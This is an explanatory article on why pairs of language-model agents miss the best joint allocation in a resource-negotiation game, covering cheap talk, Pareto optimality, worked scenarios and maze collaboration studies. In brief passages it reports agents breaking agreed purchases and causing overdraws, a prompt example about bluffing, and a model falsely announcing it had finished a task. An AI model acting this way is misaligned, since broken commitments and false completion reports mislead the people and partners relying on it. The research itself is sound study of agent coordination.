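# Why language-model agents that can find the best allocation alone miss it in pairs

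## Two agents, one pool of resources

A language model that has all the facts of a small allocation problem can usually find the division of resources with the highest total reward. When the facts are split between two agents built on such models, and each agent decides what to take after they talk, the pair often misses that division.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found this using a negotiation game they built at Stanford University and ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. A program can compute the best division for every round, so there is little doubt about whether a pair fell short of it. The cause is harder to identify, because the agents share a language, can say anything to each other, and run on the same model in half of the pairings.

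### Agents, private information and cheap talk

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which such a model receives input in ordinary language from its environment and acts on its own to accomplish a specific task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: the model that does the reasoning, a set of possible actions, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far. In each pass through the agent's loop, the model reads the history, writes out some reasoning and picks an action. The surrounding software then carries out the action and adds the result to the history for the next pass. Many agents can search the web or run code, but an agent in the Stanford game can only send a message or submit a purchase. Its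 history consists of the rules, the conversation, its own reasoning and the results of earlier rounds.

That history is the agent's context. Two copies of one model have the same weights, the numerical settings learned in training, but each has its own context and no access to what the other has read or reasoned.

Part of a context may be private information, meaning facts that bear on the best allocation and that only one agent holds at the start. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the problem with the example of a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire a worker, Sally. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks these equally likely, and has one demanding and one undemanding job to offer. Sally can tell Rayco which ability she has, but her statement is cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as costless, nonbinding, and unverifiable.

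Whether Rayco should believe Sally depends on what she wants. Suppose she is happiest in the job that fits her ability, because the easy job would bore her if she is able and the hard one would overwhelm her if she is not. Lying would only get her the wrong job, so Rayco can believe her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. She would say the same thing whether her ability was high or low, so Rayco learns nothing. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, what she says can still give Rayco a rough idea of her ability. Farrell and Rabin conclude that cheap talk often matters but does not in general lead to an efficient outcome.

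Agents in an allocation game use cheap talk to report what they need, much as Sally reports her ability, and to announce what they are going to take. The partner cannot check either statement before the decision, and an agent does not have to take what it announced.

### Why a pair is not one agent with twice the capacity

Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps one stream of memory and can draw on all of it at every step of its reasoning, while several agents have to compress what they know into messages and may lose information. Adding a second agent is therefore different from giving one agent more room to think.

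Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a short proof. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context that a single agent would have, and $M = g(C)$ the messages that agents pass on instead. Since the messages depend on the answer only through the context, the three form a chain,

$$Y \leftrightarrow C \leftrightarrow M,$$

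and a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Intuitively, an agent that holds $C$ could always write the message $M$ to itself and then decide as the receiver would, so its best decision is at least as good as the receiver's.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a single agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one, which real models do not always do. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison holds the total amount of reasoning text constant, and that several agents can do better than one when a single agent loses track of a long context or when the task calls for separate contexts or tools working in parallel. Little of this applies to a small allocation problem. Six projects, three supplies and three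 prices fit in a few lines, so the result of one agent with all of this information is a reasonable upper limit for what a pair can achieve.

But the inequality does not explain why a pair would fall below that ceiling. Facts short enough for one agent to read easily are also short enough to send. Each agent in the Stanford game could describe its projects in its first message, and both could then work from the same facts.

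The remaining difference is that each agent chooses for itself, and the two choices have to fit together. In automated planning, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* deals with controllers that must act well over a series of steps while each sees something different. With as few as two controllers, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. There is no such proof for a single controller. This result concerns the worst case over large problems, whereas a computer can search one round of the Stanford game exhaustively, so computational difficulty doesn't explain why the pairs fail there. The trouble with two separate decisions shows up even in a tiny example, once its rules are stated.

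### The rules of the Stanford game

Two agents buy from a common pool of three resources. The software gives the resources a random set of names, such as wood, stone and gold in one version and coral, pearl and trident in another, so that associations with particular words do not bias the results. The quantities are the same in every version.

| Resource | Supply per round | Cost per unit | Cost of the whole supply |
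|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Stone | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Gold | 6 | 3 | 18 |

Each agent has a budget of 18 per round and may buy at most two types of resource. The last column shows that either agent alone could buy the entire supply of any one resource.

Resources are valuable only for completing projects. Each agent has three private projects, and each completed run of a project uses a specific bundle of resources and earns the agent a fixed reward. Leftover money is worth nothing, and neither money nor resources carry over to the next round. An agent that buys too little to complete any project earns zero, but this does not affect its partner.

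A round begins with a conversation in which the agents take turns sending up to five messages each. Before every message, an agent can write private reasoning that its partner never sees. Yao and colleagues estimate that finding the best joint allocation takes at least three messages: one agent describes its projects, the other works out an allocation from both sets and proposes it, and the first checks the proposal and confirms. The limit of five messages each leaves room for some haggling.

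Each agent then submits its purchase without seeing the other's. An agent may submit before it has used all its messages, and its partner then learns that it has submitted but not what it bought. If the two purchases together exceed the supply of any resource, the round is an overdraw. It is void and both agents receive zero, whether the cause was greed or misunderstanding. After the round, each agent sees what the other bought but not what the other earned.

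Each game lasts four rounds, and the projects either stay the same or change every round. The partners either stay together or one agent's context is reset each round, as if a stranger had taken its place. The researchers also vary how far the agents' interests clash, on a scale they call the compatibility ratio.

Yao and colleagues tell each agent to "maximize your cumulative reward across all rounds", meaning its own reward. They measure the pair by its total reward but do not ask the agents to maximise that total. An agent can therefore follow its instructions exactly and still lower the pair's score. The prompt also includes a sample response, meant to show the format, in which the private reasoning reads "They might want gold. I should bluff." This example does little to suggest that the agents should cooperate.

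One of the scenarios in the paper's appendix shows how two agents can fail even when their interests do not clash at all. These are the projects, with the reward per run:

| Project | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 gold, 4 stone: 1 point | 3 gold, 3 stone: 10 points |
| B | 1 gold, 6 wood: 10 points | 2 gold, 3 wood: 5 points |
| C | 3 gold, 1 wood: 10 points | 6 gold: 8 points |

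The first agent can earn at most 10 points, by running B once or C once. Running both would use 19, one more than its budget. The second agent can also earn at most 10, by running A once or B twice. Each agent, considered alone, has two equally good plans.

If the second agent runs A, it needs 3 gold and 3 stone, which fits with either of the first agent's plans, and the pair earns the maximum of 20. If the second agent runs B twice, it needs 4 gold and 6 wood. If the first agent then runs B as well, the two ask for 12 wood when there are only 10, and if it runs C, they ask for 7 gold when there are only 6. Either way, both get nothing. From its own project list, the second agent has no reason to prefer the plan that always works to the one that always fails. A single model with both lists can identify the better plan at once. Two agents can also reach it if the first mentions its needs and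 the second works out what they imply and buys accordingly.

### Where the experiment comes from

Researchers studied such conversations between artificial agents long before language models. Walker (1995), in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, simulated two agents that had to agree on how to furnish a two-room house. Each had 12 pieces of furniture, worth between 10 and 56 points apiece, and they filled the rooms by proposing, accepting and rejecting one piece at a time in a simple artificial language. The agents worked as a team, and both knew the value of every piece from the start. Walker limited their working memory, so each agent could reason only with the facts it could retrieve at that moment. This let her test whether it helps to remind a partner of something it already knows, which earlier theories of conversation had treated as waste.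 She scored each pair by the quality of its plan minus the effort both agents put into talking, reasoning and remembering.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) was one of several studies that year in which language models bargained with one another. It used three games. In the first, two agents traded from stocks of 25 and 5 units of two goods. In the second, they split 100 dollars. In the third, a seller whose costs were 40 bargained with a buyer willing to pay up to 60, and each knew only its own figure. The study recorded which agent came away with more, and how much. These games test bargaining skill well, but they can reveal little about coordination, because every deal yields the same total and a pair can lose joint value only by failing to agree. In the third game, for example, the seller and buyer gain 20 between them whether the price is 45 or 55.

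In late 2025, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues directly compared models working alone with the same models working in pairs in *The Collaboration Gap*. They used a maze task borrowed from 1980s studies of human conversation. They made two copies of each maze and hid about half of the squares in each, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. One model received both copies and looked for a route by itself. Then two instances of that model received one copy each and had to agree on every move. They tested 32 models this way and prescribed no message format apart from a phrase to signal completion.

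In *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues extended the method to 32 kinds of puzzle that one model with full information should solve without much difficulty. They subtract the pair's score from the solo score and treat the difference as the loss from coordination. They complain that developers tend to assume this loss is zero. The idea behind the measure goes back to the economist Jacob Marschak, whose 1955 theory of teams deals with people who share a goal but have different information.

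Yao and colleagues' Stanford game, from May 2026, resembles the mazes and puzzles, except that each agent has its own projects and its own reward, whereas in the earlier tasks both agents want the same answer. This is closer to how agents acting for different people would interact. It also makes a failure harder to diagnose, since a pair may miss the best total because the agents misunderstood each other or because one of them put its own reward first.

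## What counts as the best joint allocation

Yao and colleagues measure a pair by the sum of its two rewards, so for them the best allocation, or joint optimum, is one with the highest possible sum. But in their abstract they write that pairs fail to reach "Pareto-optimal allocations", which is a weaker standard. A pair can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation and still miss the highest sum, which happens easily in the scenarios where the agents' interests clash.

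### Best in total, Pareto-optimal and fair

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, give the usual definitions. An allocation $a$ is Pareto-optimal if there is no other feasible allocation $a'$ with

$$U_i(a') \ge U_i(a) \text{ for every agent } i, \qquad U_j(a') > U_j(a) \text{ for at least one agent } j,$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s reward. Every joint optimum is Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped one agent without hurting the other would raise the sum. The converse is false, since a change can raise the sum and still hurt someone.

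Neither standard measures fairness. Hua and colleagues use one of many definitions of fairness, envy-freeness, which requires each agent to value its own share at least as highly as the other's. That is, $U_i(L_i) \ge U_i(L_j)$, where $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the two shares. Each agent judges both shares by its own rewards, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a point for one agent is worth as much as a point for the other.

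*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a bargaining test simple enough to show all three standards. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent earns 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, while the second earns 1 per unit of A and 2 per unit of B. The first two rows below are cases from the paper, and the last follows from the same numbers. Here and below, the first agent's reward comes first in each bracket.

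| Division | Rewards | Sum | Pareto-optimal? | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of A to the first agent, all of B to the second | (200, 200) | 400 | yes | yes |
| Half of each good to each agent | (150, 150) | 300 | no | yes |
| Everything to the first agent | (300, 0) | 300 | yes | no |

The last two divisions have the same sum, so a measure based on the sum rates them as equally bad. The even split is not Pareto optimal, because both agents could gain from a different division. Giving the first agent everything is Pareto optimal, because any change would make that agent worse off.

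In some negotiations the two measures agree. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), language-model buyers and sellers negotiate a price together with other terms, such as delivery time or the length of a lease. The price lowers the buyer's reward and raises the seller's by the same amount, so it cancels out of the sum. If the two settle on terms that leave some joint value unused, they could switch to better terms and set the price so that both gain, which means their first contract was not Pareto-optimal. With one buyer and one seller, therefore, a contract is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the joint surplus. The agents in the Stanford game cannot pay each other, so a pair can fall short of the highest sum even when no change would benefit both.

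### Finding the optimum by computer

An agent in the Stanford game can make 174 different whole-unit purchases per round, including buying nothing, so two agents have 174 × 174 = 30,276 combinations. A program can check them all, discard those that exceed the supply, work out the best projects to run with each remaining purchase, and keep the highest sum.

The same search can list every Pareto-optimal outcome, a set called the Pareto frontier. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses exhaustive enumeration to find the exact frontier for negotiated contracts whose results do not depend on chance, but has to estimate it when they do. Several of the contracts its agents negotiated lie on or near the exact frontier.

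Larger problems need integer programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum of whole numbers subject to limits on other weighted sums. The Stanford game fits this form too. Let $n_{ip}$ be the number of times agent $i$ runs project $p$, $r_{ip}$ the reward per run, $q_{ipk}$ the units of resource $k$ that one run uses, $S_k$ the supply of that resource and $c_k$ its price. The problem is then to

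$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,p} r_{ip}\,n_{ip}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{i,p} q_{ipk}\,n_{ip} \le S_k \text{ for each resource } k, \qquad \sum_{p,k} c_k\,q_{ipk}\,n_{ip} \le 18 \text{ for each agent } i,$$

with the further condition that neither agent's runs use more than two types of resource. A solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once by showing that none of them could beat the best solution found so far.

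Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, use such a solver for tasks in which agents share one reward. In one task, two agents plan a menu from a limited stock of ingredients for guests with different tastes, and each agent has only part of the relevant figures. The solver has all of them, so its answer is an upper bound on what the agents can achieve. In a variant of the task, the agents get incomplete verbal descriptions of the guests' tastes. Even an agent that has read every description may be unable to find the optimum, so missing it does not prove that the agents failed to coordinate. The Stanford game does not have this problem because the two project lists and the public rules together determine the optimum exactly.

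In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study three players who start with coloured chips, which they value differently, and trade them. The researchers compute the highest total value by linear programming, a related method that allows fractions, and require that no player ends up worse off than at the start. The Stanford benchmark lacks this requirement, which gives a player with valuable chips some protection. Adding it to the Stanford game would make no difference, because both agents start each round with nothing and any reward is an improvement. The researchers also note that several allocations may reach the highest total, although the total is unique.

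### The compatibility ratio

To say how far two agents' interests clash, Yao and colleagues compare what the agents can earn together with what each could earn alone. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the most that each agent could earn with the whole pool to itself, still within its own budget. Their sum is $C$, and $M$ is the joint reward at the joint optimum. The compatibility ratio is

$$\frac{M}{C} = \frac{M}{V_1 + V_2}.$$

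The ratio cannot exceed 1, because sharing the pool never lets an agent earn more than it could earn alone. It cannot fall below 0.5, because one agent could always take its best solo allocation while the other buys nothing. $M$ is therefore at least the larger of $V_1$ and $V_2$, which is at least half their sum.

The game's designers aim for equal solo maxima, $V_1 = V_2 = V$, which gives $C = 2V$. A ratio of 0.5 then means that

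$$M = 0.5 \times 2V = V.$$

So at a ratio of 0.5, which is classed as "low compatibility," the two agents together can earn only what one of them could earn with the whole pool. The published scenario gen_053 has a ratio of 0.50. Its second agent can earn at most 12 alone, by twice running a project that takes 3 wood and 2 gold and pays 6. The first agent's solo maximum is also 12, so the most the pair can earn together is 12, which they can reach by leaving the whole pool to one agent.

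gen_017, in the middle of the scale at 0.83, shows a partial conflict. Each agent could earn 9 alone by running a project three times, but both projects need 3 stone per run, and there is only enough stone for three runs in total. Whichever agent gives up the stone can still earn 6 from a project that uses gold, so the pair can reach (9, 6) or (6, 9). Either way they total 15, compared with 18 for the sum of their solo maximums. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can earn their solo maximum in the same round.

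Yao and colleagues generate these scenarios by simulated annealing. Their program starts with six random projects, three for each agent, and repeatedly makes small changes to the requirements, the rewards and the way projects are assigned. Simulated annealing generally keeps changes that improve the result, and early on it also accepts some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck at the first passable answer. The program's goal is to reduce a penalty that grows as a scenario departs from the target ratio, with a tolerance of 0.05. The penalty also favours equal solo maxima, projects that each agent has enough resources for, more than one joint optimum, and "swap fairness", meaning that the joint optimum can favour either agent equally, as in gen_017. The researchers then keep only scenarios that every model in the study solves alone at the first attempt.

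The published pool has fifteen scenarios: four at about 0.5, five at about 0.8 and six at 1.0. The results for strongly conflicting interests therefore come from only four sets of projects, played many times under different resource names. Two of the four are worth working through by hand.

### A scenario with lopsided optima

The first is gen_012, with a published ratio of 0.54. Its projects are as follows, with the reward per run:

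| Project | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 stone: 9 points | 3 gold: 1 point |
| B | 2 gold, 3 stone: 4 points | 1 wood, 3 stone: 9 points |
| C | 2 gold, 1 wood: 1 point | 2 stone: 4 points |

The figures below are calculated from this table and the rules of the game. Both agents want stone, and there are 10 units of it. Alone, the first agent could earn 27 by running A three times, which uses 13.5 of its budget of 18. The second could also earn 27 alone by running B three times, using 16.5 of its budget. So $C$ is 54.

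We can find $M$ by considering how often the first agent runs A. Its project B uses just as much stone as A and yields less, so running B never helps.

| First agent runs A | Stone left over | Second agent's best reply | Rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three times | 1 | A twice, with 6 gold | (27, 2) | 29 |
| twice | 4 | B once | (18, 9) | 27 |
| once | 7 | B twice | (9, 18) | 27 |
| never (runs C twice) | 10 | B three times | (2, 27) | 29 |

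The joint optimum is 29, and 29/54 is 0.54, which matches the published ratio. Only (27, 2) and (2, 27) reach a total of 29. In both, one agent takes nearly all the stone and the other gets 2 points.

All four rows are Pareto-optimal, meaning neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. Starting from (18, 9), the first agent can do better only by running A a third time, which leaves its partner with 2. The second agent can do better only if it gets more than 4 stone, and then the first can no longer run A twice. The efficiency of (18, 9) is 27/29, or 93%, yet a round that ends there counts as a miss. In one recorded game on this scenario, the agents agreed on purchases that would have produced (18, 9), but then one bought more than its share and caused an overdraw. If both had kept the agreement, the round would still have counted as a miss under the optimum rate.

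If the agents could transfer points to each other, both could do better than (18, 9). They could play (27, 2), and the first agent could give the second 8 points, for a result of (19, 10). Without the limit of two resource types, they could also reach (19, 10) if the first agent ran A twice and C once while the second ran A and B once each. That allocation has the same total as (27, 2), 29, but splits it far more evenly.

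Suppose the agents split the stone equally, five units each. The first agent can run A only once and has 2 stone to spare. The second also buys 1 wood and runs B and C once each. The rewards are (9, 13), for a sum of 22 and an efficiency of 76%. This allocation is not Pareto-optimal, because if the first agent gave one of its spare units to the second, the second could run B twice and earn 18 instead of 13, while the first would still earn 9.

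The equal split, however, is envy-free, because the first agent would earn 9 from either share and the second would earn only 8 from its partner's five stone. None of the four Pareto-optimal outcomes is envy-free. At (18, 9), the second agent could earn 12 from its partner's six stone, and at (9, 18), the first could earn 18 from its partner's purchase. Whenever one agent holds six or more stone, the other would prefer that agent's share to its own. An envy-free division can therefore give neither agent more than five stone, and it can yield at most 22. Hua and colleagues, who design a negotiating procedure for agents that do not know each other's values, assume that two agents will agree only on an envy-free division. That would cap a pair's efficiency at 76% in this scenario.

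Over a whole game, the most lopsided rounds can add up to the best even outcome. If the projects stay the same, agents that take turns at the two optima earn (27 + 2)/2 = 14.5 points each per round on average, while agents that alternate between (18, 9) and (9, 18) earn 13.5. Over four rounds, that gives each agent 58 points instead of 54. Pairs rarely alternate in practice, however, and an agent that accepts 2 points in the first round has only its partner's promise that it will get 27 later.

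### An equal division that still counts as a miss

One could argue that the score should reject (18, 9) in gen_012, since that outcome is unequal and its sum is not the highest. That argument does not apply to the second scenario, gen_062, which has a ratio of 0.53.

| Project | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 stone: 3 points | 1 gold, 4 wood: 7 points |
| B | 5 gold: 1 point | 3 stone, 6 wood: 4 points |
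| C | 1 stone, 5 wood: 9 points | 5 stone, 1 wood: 9 points |

Each agent could earn 18 alone by running C twice. Together they can each run C once, which uses 6 stone and 6 wood and gives (9, 9). Neither would earn anything from the other's share.

This outcome is also Pareto-optimal. The first agent's only possible rewards above 9 are 12 and 18. If it earns 12, by running A and C, the second agent can earn at most 7. If it earns 18, it uses all the wood, so the second agent can't run any of its projects, which all need wood. The second agent's only possible rewards above 9 are 14 and 18, which leave the first agent with at most 3 and 1, respectively.

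The joint optima here are (12, 7) and (1, 18), which both add up to 19, one more than (9, 9). Under the optimum rate, a round that ends at (1, 18) is therefore a success, while one that ends at (9, 9) is a failure despite an efficiency of 18/19, or 95%. Neither optimum is envy-free. One favours the first agent by 5 points and the other favours the second by 17, so they are not mirror images, and the generator achieved swap fairness only loosely.

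As in gen_012, the limit on resource types affects the best joint allocation. If the second agent could buy all three types, it could run A and C together for 16 points while the first ran C for 9, and the pair would earn 25.

A recorded round on gen_062 shows how naturally agents arrive at the equal outcome. One agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner. Each share was enough to run C once, and the partner accepted. The proposer then bought all 10 wood, which caused an overdraw. Breaking the agreement lost the pair 18 points, while a joint optimum would have earned them one point more than the agreed plan.

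### What the three scores measure

Yao and colleagues report an overdraw rate, an efficiency and an optimum rate, and the same play can look very different depending on which measure is used. For example, one pair playing gen_012 might always end at (18, 9), while another might reach a joint optimum in half its rounds and overdraw in the rest.

| | Overdraw rate | Efficiency | Optimum rate | Average joint reward |
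|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (18, 9) | 0% | 93% | 0% | 27 |
| Half optimal, half overdrawn | 50% | 50% | 50% | 14.5 |

Judged by the optimum rate alone, the second pair is far better, though it earns little more than half as much.

The overdraw rate does not distinguish between a misunderstanding, a gamble and a broken promise. It also does not measure waste, such as when an agent buys too little to finish any project.

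Efficiency takes account of every lost point, but it mixes rounds that failed completely with rounds that were merely imperfect. Since an overdrawn round scores zero, average efficiency is the product of two things:

$$\text{efficiency} = (1 - \text{overdraw rate}) \times \text{average efficiency of the other rounds}.$$

Wang and colleagues report equivalent figures for their own tasks, which show why it helps to separate feasibility from the quality of feasible decisions. When teams of three agents divided up ten jobs without outside tools, teams built on GPT-5.1 achieved 80% of the maximum reward and teams built on DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved 53%. But 98% of the GPT-5.1 teams' decisions were feasible, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Dividing reward by feasibility gives about 82% for GPT-5.1 and 87% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the DeepSeek teams' feasible decisions were slightly better on average.

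The optimum rate is the strictest of the three, since it gives no credit for coming close. It measures whether a pair found the best plan and carried it out. When the agents' interests conflict, though, it also depends on whether one agent was willing to accept a small reward to make the pair's total slightly larger.

Unlike these scores, the one Liu and colleagues build rewards an even division. They divide each agent's reward by the maximum joint surplus and compute $4 r_b r_s$, where $r_b$ and $r_s$ are the resulting shares for buyer and seller. This reaches 1 only when the pair achieves the full surplus and splits it equally. Applied to gen_012, the formula gives 0.26 for the joint optimum (27, 2), 0.56 for the wasteful (9, 13) and 0.77 for (18, 9), so the joint optimum scores below the allocation with the smallest sum. Alternating between the two optima gives each agent an average of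 14.5 and scores 1.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that, in practice, an agreement can fail on efficiency or fairness without failing on both. Across their buyer and seller tasks, the average agreement captured between 57% and 67% of the maximum surplus, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5 points of the frontier in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model, but only 8.5% of all its agreements were both that efficient and reasonably even. GPT-5.4 came that close in 14.5% of its agreements, and 8.1% of all its agreements met both criteria.

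Yao and colleagues' optimum rate does not fully support their claim that pairs fail to reach Pareto-optimal allocations, because the rate counts only joint optima. For example, (18, 9) in gen_012 and (9, 9) in gen_062 are counted as failures although both are Pareto-optimal. The true share of Pareto-optimal rounds is at least as high as the optimum rate, and it may be considerably higher in the four scenarios with the sharpest conflict.

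The objection does not apply at a ratio of 1.0, where both agents can earn their solo maximum at once. Every Pareto-optimal allocation is then a joint optimum, so if a pair misses the optimum in one of these six scenarios, at least one agent could have scored higher without lowering its partner's score.

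## What it means that a model can solve the problem alone

Two agents whose interests do not clash may still miss the joint optimum because the models cannot work out the answer. Researchers use a solo baseline, in which one model works on the problem alone, to rule out this explanation. How much the baseline rules out depends on how they test the lone model.

### One success per scenario

Yao and colleagues keep a scenario only if each of the three models solves it at the first attempt when given both project lists. From this filter, they conclude that the coordination gap is "not attributable to individual reasoning limitations", which is a stronger claim than the filter supports.

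One success shows that a model can solve a scenario, but not how often it does. Suppose each of the three models solves a certain kind of scenario 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will succeed on the first attempt in 0.8³, or 51%, of such scenarios. Those scenarios will pass the filter, but each model will still fail them one time in five on later attempts. Because the filter discards every scenario that any model failed, the perfect record on the rest can't be used to estimate the true success rate. Repeated solo attempts at the fifteen published scenarios would give an estimate.

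Playing the game also takes more reasoning than passing the test. A player reconsiders its options after every message, usually with incomplete information. In one recorded game on gen_012, Sonnet's private reasoning includes a plan to buy 12 wood when the supply is 10, and another to run a project four times with a third of the stone needed. Sonnet noticed the second mistake, and neither caused the overdraw that followed, but they show that a model can make mistakes while negotiating over a scenario it once solved correctly.

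The goal also differs, because a model passes the filter by naming an allocation with the highest total reward, whereas in the game each player is prompted to maximise its own. A lone solver can answer (27, 2) in gen_012 without giving up any points, but a pair can reach that outcome only if one player settles for 2 points. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that separating communication failures from "rational defection" remains future work.

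This second problem disappears at a compatibility ratio of 1.0, where the two goals coincide, but the doubt about reliability remains. A cleaner comparison would give the lone model and the pair the same goal and run both many times.

### The maze study

Davidson and colleagues made such a comparison with their half-hidden mazes. The main experiment used 6×6 grids in which 30% of the cells were walls and the shortest route took 7 to 9 steps on average. Each of the 32 models did 100 runs in each of three conditions.

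| Condition | What the model sees | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full map | The whole maze | Write out a complete route, then review it once |
| Both half-maps | Both incomplete copies | The same |
| Pair | One incomplete copy per agent | Agree with a second copy of itself on every move, within 50 turns |

The middle condition matters because an agent that receives its partner's full observation may still be unable to turn it into a correct answer, so *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) is right that sharing everything may not be enough. If a model does worse with two half-maps than with the full map, it has trouble combining split information. Any further drop when it works in a pair comes from dividing the job between two agents.

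The agents could describe the maze however they liked, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, extract the agreed route from each transcript. A program then tried many ways of numbering the rows and columns and used the interpretation most favourable to the agents. The main score, called the weighted outcome, gives partial credit:

$$\text{weighted outcome} = \frac{a-b}{a},$$

where $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and $b$ is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route is 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps short, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Agents that never move score 0, and agents that end up farther from the goal than they started get a negative score.

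With the full map, most models scored above 0.5 and half were close to perfect. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps. In pairs, nearly every model did significantly worse than it had alone. The table shows how some models did when paired with a copy of themselves.

| Model | Weighted outcome in a pair | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
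| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

The partial credit makes the weaker pairs look better than they were. GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies of it averaged a score of 0.39 while reaching the goal in only 1% of runs. Even o3, which averaged 0.88, failed to finish a third of its mazes.

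Davidson and colleagues found especially large drops among distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones), such as GPT-5 nano. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since Grok 3 mini, which its developer xAI says is not distilled, did far better than Grok 3.

GPT-5 did almost as well in pairs as alone. The researchers traced its few failures to their own software, which did not recognise coordinates written in the style "r1c1". Its pairs lost little even on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, so at least one model of 2025 could already handle a maze divided between two agents.

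### What changes besides the partner

The drop from the second condition to the third reflects a change in the task as well as the effect of collaboration. A lone model writes out the whole route and then gets a prompt to check and correct it. A pair gets no such prompt and has to move one step at a time. Each move takes effect as soon as both agents agree, and stepping into a wall ends the game. The study did not include a condition in which a single model has both half-maps and walks the maze step by step, which would show how much of the drop is due to this format.

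Both prompts also tell the model that the game is timed and that it should hurry. This pressure may hurt pairs more than lone models, since a lone model has nobody to describe its map to, but the experiment does not test this.

Some pairs lost points for reasons unrelated to the maze. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore. The rules did not forbid this, but the grading software counted it as a failure, so the model's score of 0.48 is too low. Cohere's Command A sometimes announced that it had finished when it had not. Davidson and colleagues consider such cases too rare to explain the overall gap. They also had two other models regrade a sample of the pair transcripts. At least one of them disagreed on 29% of the runs that GPT-4.1 had counted as successes and on 5% of the failures, but taking the majority verdict changed the average weighted outcome by only 0.01.

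The length of the conversations is also unlikely to explain the failures. Most conversations ended within 20 to 40 messages, each typically under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and failed runs rarely reached the 50-turn limit.

The method works only for problems that a model can easily solve alone. On mazes larger than 6×6, most models did much worse with two half-maps even without a partner. If a model cannot solve a 10×10 maze alone, a pair's failure on that maze is weak evidence about collaboration.

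### The collaboration tax

Sun and colleagues define their general version of this measure, the collaboration tax, for a model $M$ and a task $T$ as

$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M,T).$$

Here $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score of one copy of the model given the whole problem, and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies each given part of it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each average covers 50 runs. When the two agents are different models, the pair's score is subtracted from the better model's solo score.

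A task has to meet four requirements, and the paper's appendix gives a reason for each:

- A single model with the full problem should solve it easily. Otherwise a tax near zero might only mean that the lone model and the pair both failed.
- Neither agent's part should be enough to find the answer. An agent that held the whole problem could ignore its partner, and the tax would be zero however badly the two communicated.
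- A program must be able to score the answer, so that the grading adds no randomness of its own.
- There must be several ways to describe the same content, such as counting rows from the top or from the bottom. Otherwise one agent could paste its part into a message and the other could carry on like a lone solver.

The fourth requirement raises the tax by design, because it selects tasks in which misunderstandings are likely. A high average tax on these tasks does not show that agents would lose as much on tasks with a standard way of stating the facts. The Stanford game leaves less room for misunderstanding, because an agent can copy its project list into one message.

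The tasks do not always meet the first requirement. Across the eleven models tested, the average solo score is 0.897 on relational tasks, such as questions about family trees, 0.867 on constraint puzzles, such as scheduling, and 0.748 on spatial tasks. GPT-5 averages 0.994 over all 32 tasks, while GPT-4o mini averages 0.575. By the paper's reasoning, the tax for a model like GPT-4o mini reflects both poor coordination and poor problem-solving. Sun and colleagues also report the tax as a share of the solo score, which adjusts for the lower solo score but does not separate the two causes.

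They do, however, repeat the maze study's middle condition by giving one model both partial views. On spatial tasks, the average score is 0.748 for one model with the full problem, 0.699 for one model with two partial views, and 0.426 for a pair, so about 85% of the loss appears only when a second agent is involved. The share is 86% on relational tasks and 80% on constraint puzzles. Merging two partial views is evidently not the main difficulty for a single model.

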